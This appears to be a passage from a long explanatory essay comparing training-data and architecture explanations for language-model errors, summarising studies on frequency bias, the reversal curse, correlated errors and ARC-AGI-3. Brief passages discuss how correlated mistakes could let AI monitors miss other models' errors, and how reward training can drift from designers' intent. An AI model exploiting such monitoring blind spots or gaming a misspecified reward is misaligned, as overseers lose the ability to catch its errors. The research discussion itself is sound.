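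The spelling errors support the diet explanation if the tokenizer counts as part of the training diet, because much the same network spells well once it receives letters. They support the alien-architecture explanation if the tokenizer counts as architecture, because replacing that one fixed part removed the error. Cosma and colleagues call their letter module an architectural change, though it works by giving the network information that the tokenizer had left out. Under either label, an engineer who wants better spelling has to get the letters to the network. Neither label explains why some models miscount whole words, since missing letters do not cause that error.

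## Language model errors that come from learning to predict text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to count rows of identical letters. It answered 30 for a row of 30 letters, but also for a row of 29. People write the number 30 much more often than 29. Over lists of up to 100 items, GPT-4's accuracy followed how common the correct number was in web text more closely than how large it was, whether the items were letters or whole words.

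McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors of this kind from the way language models learn. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each token of a vast amount of internet text from the tokens before it. A model trained this way should do better on whatever is common in text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. Biologists reason similarly when they expect a bird that buries thousands of seeds to have a good memory for places. Predicting an error from the training data and then looking for it is a stronger test than explaining an error after finding it, because the prediction can turn out wrong.

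### How a likely answer beats the right one

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". People use this shift in online forums to hide spoilers, so web text contains many examples. Each coded message has only one correct solution, even if it sounds odd.

A model decoding a message has to find the most probable answer given the message. By Bayes' rule,

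P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is the evidence, or how well the answer fits the coded letters. The second is the *prior*, or how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the evidence is zero for every answer except the right one, so the prior makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives wrong answers a small chance, and the prior can then determine which answer it gives.

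One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "owl" a 90% chance of producing the code "bjy" and "own" a 1% chance, and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The score for "own" is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the score for "owl" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the model answers "own". To answer "owl", it would have to give "own" less than a 0.09% chance of producing "bjy". If the sentence really ends in "own", the code and the prior both favor the right answer, so even a poor decoder succeeds.

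GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, and both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one. The researchers claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does.

The main test used 100 sentences from a news site, which were made less likely first by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumble.

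With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 had barely learned, it sometimes answered with famous quotations, including the start of "To be or not to be". This also fits the formula, because the prior has the most influence when the evidence is weakest.

### Common tasks and rare ones

A model should also do better at tasks that appear often in text, because it gets more practice at them. McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that need nearly the same procedure. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

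| Task | More common version | Score | Less common version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32 | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

The common sum converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows are the most informative. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 had trouble with reverse alphabetical order but not with descending order, so sorting backwards is not hard for it in general.

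Tokenization cannot explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that each formed a single token. The frequency of each shift explains the results only partly. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common of the 25 possible shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on the rest. But it did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the web text they used to count shifts may differ from GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

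### A model trained to reason

In 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in hidden intermediate steps before answering. If the errors come from the objective of predicting text, adding a second objective should reduce them but leave traces of the first. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* by repeating some of their earlier tests on o1. They assumed that o1 had also been trained to predict text, which is likely, although OpenAI had not said so explicitly.

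On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both versions. Either the frequency effect had disappeared or the tasks had become too easy to reveal it. To find out which, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers with unlikely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second letters.

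The effect of answer probability was easier to see. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest the bias could arise as the model writes each step or as it chooses between lines of reasoning. They propose using a program for such tasks, since it involves no probabilities.

The preview of o1 is now several generations old, and newer models probably solve most of these ciphers. High scores alone would not show that the effect has disappeared, because a model that gets everything right has no errors to compare. A fair test of a current model would make the tasks harder until it starts to fail, or compare how many tokens it uses on common and rare versions of them.

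### Facts that work in only one direction

The training objective also affects how a model stores facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-3, meaning they continued its training on a small set of new material. To control what the model had learned, they used facts about invented people, which it could not have read before. The name always came first in 30 of the facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that facts of this kind are reversible.

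When a question followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, GPT-3 was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. This held at every model size from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

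The evidence from questions about real people is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Given a celebrity, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Some of that gap could come from training that discourages GPT-4 from giving out personal information, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

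The models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, and GPT-3 did so almost every time when Berglund and colleagues tested it. The models fail only when they have to learn the fact through training.

The reason lies in what next-token prediction rewards. The probability of a sentence that contains A and then B can be written in two ways:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Training on "A is B" raises the model's P(A) and P(B | A). If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, learning these would also settle P(B) and P(A | B). But a network calculates P(A | B) from a different prompt that starts with B, and nothing in the training makes the two calculations agree. Berglund and colleagues call the weight change "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

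### Teaching the other direction

The simplest fix is to change the training data and keep the objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping chosen pieces, such as names, intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington might become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers say that adding more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the less usual order.

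Reversing the text token by token does not work, because the name then comes out backwards too. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) compares this reversal with a different training objective. It hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, and trains the model to restore the hidden ones from the rest. The model is therefore trained to predict early words from late ones as well as late words from early ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the direction missing from the training text.

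| Training | Made-up pairs | Invented biographies | Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Next token, plus copies reversed token by token | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| Random share of tokens hidden | 100 | 68 | 7.9 |

The new objective removed the error on the artificial pairs but helped only a little on real text. It also made learning harder. On the biographies, accuracy in the missing direction kept rising long after accuracy in the other direction had reached 100%. On Wikipedia facts, the model trained with the new objective scored 11% in the ordinary direction, slightly below the next-token model's 14%.

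Kitouni and colleagues gave each objective an architecture suited to it, so either the objective or the architecture could have explained their results. They also ran all the objectives on a single architecture and got consistent results, so the objective was responsible. Changing the transformer alone seems to help less. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found that the error persisted when each token had a much smaller internal representation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal test where Llama got none right. It describes the objective as one contributing factor.

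Some facts cannot be reversed. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on copies of sentences with the names swapped and no sign that the order had changed, it drew this kind of false conclusion 44% of the time. Marking the swapped copies solved the problem, and a model trained to restore hidden tokens never made the mistake.

A third repair replaces left-to-right writing. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents LLaDA, which starts from a fully hidden text and fills it in over several steps. According to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of such systems, LLaDA still uses a transformer and learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens. The repair is therefore mainly a new training objective, with one small change to the architecture that lets each position draw on later words as well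 as earlier ones.

LLaDA's developers tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to produce the next or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA had by far the smallest gap between the two directions, mostly because it did much worse than the others on the next line. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on the previous line was 4.4 points, which could be due to chance because there were so few poems.

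Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what these repairs teach a model. One of their methods keeps an ordinary left-to-right model. Each training example contains the same fact twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full, and the model learns to predict the tokens of the full copy. If the blanks hide the name, the model has to predict the name from the description. The researchers count this as a new objective, but the model is still trained to predict the next token, so the method changes the data at least as much as the objective.

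This method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 99.5% on artificial facts and 45% on invented celebrities. When the blanks never covered the name, accuracy was 0% on every data set where this check was possible. The same happened with a model that reads in both directions and learns only by filling in blanks. Reading in both directions was therefore not enough without practice on the reversed question itself.

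The repaired models also seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. The internal activity for the two was no more alike than for many unrelated facts, and a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The classifier could find only linear relationships, so a more complicated link may exist. But if the two are stored separately, the repairs give a model a second fact to remember without teaching it that the first implies the second.

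### People also recall better forwards

People have trouble with reversed order too. Most can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall a list in reverse. In one of those studies, changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people recall in different ways in each direction. Apes and monkeys often fail to reverse an association they learned in one order.

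However, these studies mostly concern sequences. Few people could supply the previous line of a poem as easily as the next, so the similar gap in GPT-4o's scores on the poems may be fairly human. But someone who has learned a fact about one person, such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", can normally say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero.

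The comparison also favors the person, who can think about the sentence while reading it, reverse it and remember both versions. GPT-3 could also reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, but nothing in its training made it do so while it was learning. A person may therefore create some of the missing training data. That would be a difference in the learner, although an engineer could imitate it by having a model write reversed sentences and then training on them.

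### Where human biases enter a model

Language models also make some well-known human errors. Like people, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. Such *cognitive biases* could come from pretraining or from *instruction tuning*, the later stage in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers.

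Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between two models with published training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases.

Each bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a misleading addition. For *anchoring*, the neutral version asks what level of resources to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the level should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model leans the way people are expected to.

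The two models suited the test because tuning had originally pushed them in opposite directions. One score measured whether a model's beliefs affect its judgement of logically valid arguments. Tuning had raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. If the instruction data had caused these patterns, swapping the data should have swapped the patterns too. Instead, models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on two shared data sets gave the same result.

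Before tuning, though, both models scored close to zero on the three biases that the researchers used to choose them, so pretraining did not fully produce these biases. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that becomes visible only after tuning.

The study shows which stage matters more, but it cannot separate architecture from training diet. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, pretraining objective and pretraining text, and swapping their instruction data did not separate these differences. Lewontin's warning about variation also applies here. If the two sets of instruction data were more alike than the two pretrained models, tuning would look less important than it is. The main experiment also used a form of tuning that takes less compute but restricts how a model can change, although the Llama and Mistral versions used full tuning.

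A model could have picked up these biases from text written by people who have them. The training diet would then have produced a human error, but the model would make it for a different reason than people do. The swap did not test this, because it never changed the pretraining text by itself.

### Would a person trained on text make these errors?

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. They expect people to depend much less on frequency than language models do, because someone decoding a message can apply the same procedure whatever the shift or the answer. But they think people would often write "own" for "owl". Similarly, readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

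In Bayesian terms, a model's prior comes from its training text, and a person who learned only from that text would probably acquire a similar one. But the prior changes the answer only when the evidence leaves room for mistakes, and how much room it leaves depends partly on the learner. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 2 are rare, so GPT-4 had little practice with them, but their rarity does not explain why practice with shifts of 1 and 3 did not carry over.

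A person who had worked out the rule from those two shifts could do all 25. The networks that failed on an upright digit after seeing it at seven other angles had a similar difficulty, even though they classified images instead of predicting text, so learning by gradient descent from examples could be part of the cause. It is unknown whether a person who had only ever read text, with no one to explain ciphers, would find the rule or learn the common cases separately.

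The transformer architecture may also cause errors, as it does when position codes disrupt long strings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so McCoy and colleagues' experiments cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. The subtitle of *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes the reversal curse as a limitation of transformers, and its title names a possible cause, difficulty in linking information about the same thing. Kitouni and colleagues found that one architecture failed or succeeded depending on the objective, which is evidence against the architecture being the only cause. Another test would be to train a recurrent network left to right on the same sentences. If it could answer the reversed questions, the objective alone would not be enough to cause the error.

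## What each explanation predicts for more capable systems

OpenAI's o1 made fewer of GPT-4's errors but still showed traces of them. The two explanations lead to different forecasts about whether such traces will fade, persist or give way to new errors as systems improve.

If errors come mainly from the training diet, they should change when the diet does. Networks trained on broader, more human-like material should make fewer errors that people don't make, and their remaining errors should look more like people's. Networks of different designs trained on the same material should make the same errors. When developers discover an error, the right training data should remove it permanently.

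If errors come mainly from architecture, some of them should persist no matter how much data a system is trained on. More training might remove an error on one test, but the error would reappear on a new task that needs the same missing ability. Networks that share an architecture should also make similar errors, even if they learned from different data.

On a mixed view, machines and people should agree where training examples are dense and disagree elsewhere. In the two-number network, for example, the training photographs determined the answers for ordinary cats and elephants but not for the elephant-skinned cat. As training data grow, the disagreements should shift to increasingly rare inputs without disappearing.

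These predictions are hard to test because newer systems usually differ from older ones in size, data, objective and architecture at once. Larger datasets are also not necessarily more like human experience, since web pictures lack the continuous views a child learns from. A defender of the diet explanation can therefore dismiss almost any disappointing result from scaling by saying the data were still the wrong kind.

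### More accurate networks, worse models of the brain

For some years, larger training sets seemed to make image networks more like people. In the 2021 comparison of 52 networks by Geirhos and colleagues, training set size had the clearest link with human-like errors. In *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) accept that error patterns had become more human, but report that networks have since become worse models of primate vision on three other measures.

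Two of the measures concern neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain important for recognising objects. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a formula that predicts each neuron's firing from the network's activity, and test the formula on new pictures. On Brain-Score, the predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that level, the predictions explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above it, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

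The second measure tested how well hundreds of networks from a public library predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys that looked at different places in natural scenes. The trend reversed there too, around 2020. By then many networks were as good as people at naming objects, and 111 of those in the library, about 30%, fell within the human range. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at this task, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

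The third measure compared the parts of a picture that people had marked as important with the pixels that most influenced each network. A ResNet50 trained on pictures altered to fool networks matched people best. More accurate networks matched people less well, as they relied more on backgrounds, watermarks and other cues that people ignore.

Linsley and colleagues then looked for the cause. Among the less accurate networks, those with larger training sets predicted the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they checked explained the differences, including size, depth, diversity of training data and whether the network was convolutional or a transformer. Neither explanation predicts this. Perhaps the more accurate networks resemble one another too much for any single cause to stand out, a problem Lewontin warned about with genes and environments. The library's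 networks also all finished their training on ImageNet labels, so they shared an objective and the last part of their training data.

The reversal counts against the simple forecast that networks will become human-like as a by-product of scale. Linsley and colleagues expect the next generation of vision models to come from training networks on human-like data, with human-like routines and objectives, as they act in moving environments. They concede that earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results, and that some features of brains, such as noisy neurons, may never emerge unless someone builds them in. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) argues that larger networks may predict the brain better without arriving at its mechanisms, because brains gained their capacity under the constraints of evolution and growth.

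Around 2019, John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Canada, made a stronger forecast. According to Nautilus, he said that deep learning would hit a wall because it is so unlike human learning. He noted that people keep getting better at ignoring clutter until about the age of 17, whereas a network's architecture never matures. The best networks now beat people at naming objects, so they have not hit that wall there. His point about maturation has held up better, since the word-learning models trained on children's video also lacked the spurt in word learning that the children showed in their second year.

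### Different networks, similar neighbours

Even if scale does not make networks more like brains, it may make them more like one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks become more alike as they scale, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

Their main measure of alignment is how much two networks agree about which pictures are similar. For a photograph of a cat, for example, each network has a list of the ten other photographs that produce the most similar activity in it. If four photographs appear on both lists, the two networks agree 40% for that cat, and their alignment is the average over many pictures. Among 78 vision networks with different architectures, objectives and training sets, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more aligned with one another than the weaker ones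 were.

Huh and colleagues found a similar trend between networks that had never shared a type of input. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision network also represented as similar. They reason that each new example or task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain as training becomes more general, and that a larger network is more likely to be capable of the best one. On this account, the networks agree because their data come from the same world, and architecture matters less with scale. They explain the resemblance between networks and brains in the same way, but note that different inputs limit convergence. Touch can reveal a shape but not its colour, so a system that only touches things cannot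 fully converge with one that sees.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can inflate many measures of similarity between networks. When two networks have many units and the test has few pictures, some of their activity will match by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a lucky match.

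To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pictures for one network, so that its activity for a cat might be paired with the other's activity for a boat. They recalculated the score each time and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. Chance affects the neighbour measure much less, because with ten neighbours among 1,001 pictures, unrelated networks would share only 1% of neighbours, whatever their size. Much of Huh and colleagues' own evidence relied on neighbours, so its core still holds.

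Researchers still dispute how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that it extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall pattern of relations, but weakens under stricter measures. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective strongly affects whether two networks with similar representations of one set of pictures also have similar representations of another. Networks trained without labels were more consistent than those trained on labels or captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may come to share a statistical model of what generates their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. The diet explanation requires only that models come to share such a statistical model.

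Similar neighbours also do not guarantee similar errors. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and found that similar internal activity did not imply similar reasoning. The mixed view would predict this if many examples pin down common concepts but few pin down a particular chain of reasoning.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

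Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct check, because researchers can see whether two models that both get a question wrong pick the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

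More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the first set, this agreement is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the second set, where each model's design was public, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer added 6.6.

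Some of this agreement may come from copying. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection. Developers can also train a model on another model's output, so the two share training data in a way outsiders can't see. The questions also contribute, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and if the official answer is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong together. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline, and the figures don't show that people would avoid these errors.

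*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared false beliefs than they appear, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

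To test whether shared data can explain such agreement without shared architecture, researchers need models that differ in design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, but a few use Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared two Falcon3 models from the same developer, one a Mamba model and the other a transformer, with transformers of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the models' probabilities. As with kappa, zero means chance agreement.

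| Pair of models | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. Their results before tuning support this, because the two Falcon3 models agreed with each other more than either did with the other developers' models. But after tuning, the Falcon3 transformer agreed more with the other developers' transformers than with the Falcon3 Mamba model. At both stages, the Falcon3 transformer agreed with Llama and Mistral more than twice as much as the Mamba model did. That looks like an effect of architecture, unless the two Falcon3 models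 learned from different data, which is possible even though they share a developer. With only one Mamba family in the comparison, shared data explains at most part of the agreement.

In their wider study of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as accuracy rose. Question difficulty did not explain this trend, which was steeper among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers tune them on similar material. The researchers warn that if the trend continues, models used to check other models will miss more and more errors.

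Models can have similar training data without sharing the same documents. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracked how closely models' predictions followed simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur, and found the same phases of training in models that differed in architecture, training data and scale. The cause could be the statistics shared by any large collection of human writing, or the objective of predicting text.

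### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Both explanations are about errors that a system makes consistently. A network that calls the elephant-skinned cat an elephant will do so every time, but a language model may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split their error into *bias*, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has only bias. A model that answers A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% of the time each has both, and variance makes up 60% of its total squared error.

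Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers predict that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

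Scattered errors fit neither explanation well. Small random deviations can build up in any long process that has no way of correcting them, whatever the system learned and however it computes. They are also the easiest errors to remove from outside the system. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. The 15 models that voted on Colombian law gained nothing because voting doesn't remove errors that the voters share.

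The models in this study are more than a year old, and the tests had clear right answers. A stronger model might also give different answers to the same question because it is justifiably uncertain between two options. The results are therefore little guide to how often today's leading models fail, but they are a reason to repeat a question before attributing a wrong answer to architecture or training diet.

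### Games that nobody has seen before

The alien-architecture explanation predicts that errors will return on new tasks. François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation look for such errors with puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two members of the public with no training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that AI systems had effectively saturated both versions, largely thanks to software built around the models.

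In the same month, the foundation released a third version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The games reward efficient exploration, and ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that models cannot memorise them. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model at the release scored 0.50%.

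The gap narrowed within six months. In ARC Prize's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that runs a model and determines what it receives at each step. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

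Both runs used the same weights and training data, so the 37-point difference came from neither. With the Standard harness, the model was like a person who forgets each move and has only a notebook to go by. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between models, because the other harness relies on features that OpenAI designed. It is less clear which score to use when comparing the model with people, who remember what they tried a minute ago. The same question arose with the reversed strings, where the result depended on whether a person could use paper. If OpenAI trained Astra to use the company's memory features, part of the gain also comes from the training diet.

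Other developers have achieved high scores with similar methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game and can have a second program build and test a working copy of the game's rules. ARC Prize leaves the community to check such results, and developers can adapt a system to the public games in ways that would not help on hidden ones.

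The designers choose tasks on which current systems fail, so each new version is guaranteed to show a gap between people and machines at release, and that gap is not evidence for the alien-architecture explanation. How long the gap lasts is more informative. An error rooted in the transformer's design should have survived the six months from March to September, but most of the gap closed in that time. That does not establish the diet explanation, because the laboratories have not published what they changed between the March and September models.

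### Learning from rewards instead of human text

Language models still learn first from human writing, but developers increasingly train them further by trial and error, rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. The two explanations predict different effects from this further training.

If the training diet explains these errors, those inherited from text should shrink as training by reward replaces training by prediction. When only the correct decoding earns a reward, training no longer favors "own" over "owl". New errors should appear wherever the reward differs from what its designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of bias. One is a model's failure to do what training rewards, which should fall as models improve, and the other is the gap between the reward and the designers' intention, which better learning does not reduce. They expect that gap to dominate in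 strong systems with badly specified rewards. Such errors would be systematic, and systems with different architectures would share them if they learned from the same reward.

Training on less human text could also make a system's errors less human. On the diet explanation, the Go program KataGo missed an obvious threat because such threats rarely came up in its self-play. By the same reasoning, trial and error in a physical world like a child's would make machines more like people, while trial and error on coding and mathematics would make them less so. Karpathy thought either outcome was possible.

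If alien architecture explains these errors, rewards would change which tasks a model practises but not its structural limits. A transformer whose position codes fail on long inputs would still fail on inputs longer than those it practised. A network that learns eight specific rotations without learning rotation in general would likewise learn the rewarded examples without learning the general rule. KataGo's weakness also fits this explanation, since the program still lost after training against the attack.

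A developer could test these forecasts by saving copies of one model during reward training and giving each copy the same ciphers, some with common answers and some with rare ones. The ciphers would need to be hard enough that every copy still fails some. If the diet explanation is right, the advantage of common answers should shrink steadily toward zero. In o1, that advantage was still large.
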